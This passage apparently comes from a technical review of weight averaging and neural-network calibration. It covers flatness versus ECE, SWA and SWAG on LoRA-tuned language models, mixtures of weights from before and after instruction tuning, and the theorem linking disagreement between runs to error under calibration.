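Averaging often finds flatter regions of the loss, and this flatness could also explain better calibration. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked curvature and ECE while training a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. On the training images, the two rose and fell together. But SAM, which searches for flat regions, had lower curvature than ordinary training and a similar peak in ECE, so flatness alone did not improve calibration.

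Their explanation is that both quantities depend on the margin, the gap between the logit of the right class and the highest other logit. With K classes, they prove that

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · average of e^(−margin)

where the margin is the smallest one within a small distance of the input. The curvature has a similar bound. A few inputs with negative margins can dominate the average, and every misclassified test image has one. Training can therefore drive the ECE on training images to zero while the network stays overconfident on test images. With the Muon optimiser this happened clearly, and the correlation between curvature and test ECE was −0.10, compared with 0.97 for SGD. Flatness is thus a poor guide to the calibration of an averaged model on new data, though the experiments did not include averaging.

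### Language models

*Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Onal, Flöge and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for averaging. The paper compares SWA with ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. It also tests SWAG, which treats the checkpoints as samples from a bell-shaped distribution around the SWA weights, draws 15 new sets of weights from that distribution and averages their predictions.

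| Questions | Accuracy: ordinary, SWA, SWAG | ECE: ordinary, SWA, SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 77.9%, 81.2%, 81.9% | 9.1, 14.9, 4.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.2%, 77.0%, 77.0% | 6.4, 14.2, 11.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 78.3%, 82.7%, 80.9% | 8.3, 14.2, 6.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.8%, 63.5%, 62.3% | 30.3, 27.9, 10.9 |

SWA raised accuracy on all four sets but clearly worsened the ECE on three. On ARC-Challenge, the ordinary model's ECE has a standard error of 19.4 points, so the small improvement there is not meaningful. The test loss rose with SWA on every set, including ARC-Challenge, where it went from 1.14 to 1.87, which confirms the problem. On questions unlike those used for fine-tuning, the ECE rose even further, for example from 15.2 to 33.1 on law questions.

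SWAG uses nearly the same average as its center, yet it had a lower ECE than SWA on all four sets. The benefit therefore came from averaging predictions over many sets of weights, which fits the results of *Model soups*. This takes about 15 times as much computation per prediction. The comparison does not show that averaging weights causes overconfidence, because SWA trained at a constant learning rate and the individual checkpoints from that run, which were not evaluated, might have been just as overconfident.

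Later evidence on SWAG is mixed. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), SWAG lowered the ECE of a LoRA model from 11.6 to 8.6 points with one setting of the sampling distribution, but the ECE was 11.7 with another.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found a much larger benefit from a different kind of weight average, which mixes a language model's weights from before and after instruction tuning. This tuning, which trains the model to follow requests, had raised the ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 2 points to 53 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mixture with 90% weight on the tuned model scored 51.0% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, compared with 50.7% for the tuned model alone, and its ECE was 7.4 points instead of 19.8.

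This gain depends on the first model in the mixture being well calibrated. A weight EMA started at the beginning of instruction tuning would also include some of the original weights, but only if its window were long compared with the tuning run. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier did not test such an EMA, and none of these language-model studies measures the calibration of an ordinary weight EMA.

### What agreement between runs implies about calibration

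Calibration also explains why the disagreement between two ordinary runs is usually close to their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, imagine an unlimited number of runs of the same training procedure, each casting one vote for the class of an input. The set of runs is calibrated if, among the inputs where a share q of runs vote for a class, that class is right for a share q. They prove that in this case

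expected disagreement between two runs = expected test error of one run

The proof is short for two classes, A and B. Among the inputs for which a share q of runs vote for A, two random runs disagree with probability 2q(1−q). Calibration means that A is the correct class for a share q of these inputs. A run errs with probability 1−q on those and with probability q on the rest, so its error rate is q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q). With q = 0.8, the disagreement and error rates are both 32%. The two rates are equal for every q, so they are also equal over all inputs.

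The theorem applies to any model, training method and source of randomness, but the calibration must hold on the test data. The equality is between averages over runs, so it need not hold for a particular pair. If calibration fails, disagreement and error differ by at most the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE), which adds up the miscalibration of the vote shares over all classes. Jiang and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18s on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in different orders and found a test error of 33.5%, a disagreement of 30.2% and a CACE of 10.1 points.

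Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the result follows almost directly from the definition of calibration, because the agreement rate is the accuracy that the votes predict for a run. They add that an ECE of zero isn't enough, because ECE measures calibration only for the top class. They also object that checking calibration requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace, a limitation that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

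This objection does not apply when the labels are known and the theorem is used in reverse. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the weight-averaged models have an error rate of 21.93% and a churn of 11.69%. If these figures are close to the averages over many runs, the CACE must be at least 10.2 points, so the weight-averaged models are not calibrated as a set. Their votes predict an accuracy of 88.3%, but a single run reaches 78.1%. Weight averaging widened the gap between error and churn on all five combinations of network and data, with the largest increase on Tiny-ImageNet, from 4.6 to 17.6 points.

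This is inferred from published error and churn figures rather than measured from the votes. It rests on only three runs per network, although churn varied little between pairs of runs. The ResNet-18 runs also differed in initial learning rate (1.2, 0.8 and 1.2) and stopping epoch, so the theorem applies only if these choices count as part of the training procedure's randomness. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 10 points.

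The averaged runs can be overconfident as a set even though each averaged network has a lower ECE than its online counterpart, because ECE measures the calibration of a single network's probabilities, while CACE measures the calibration of the votes across many networks. For example, an averaged model may give a wrong class a probability of only 55%, while nearly every other averaged run picks the same wrong class. Getting the same prediction after retraining an averaged model is therefore weaker evidence that the prediction is correct than it may seem.
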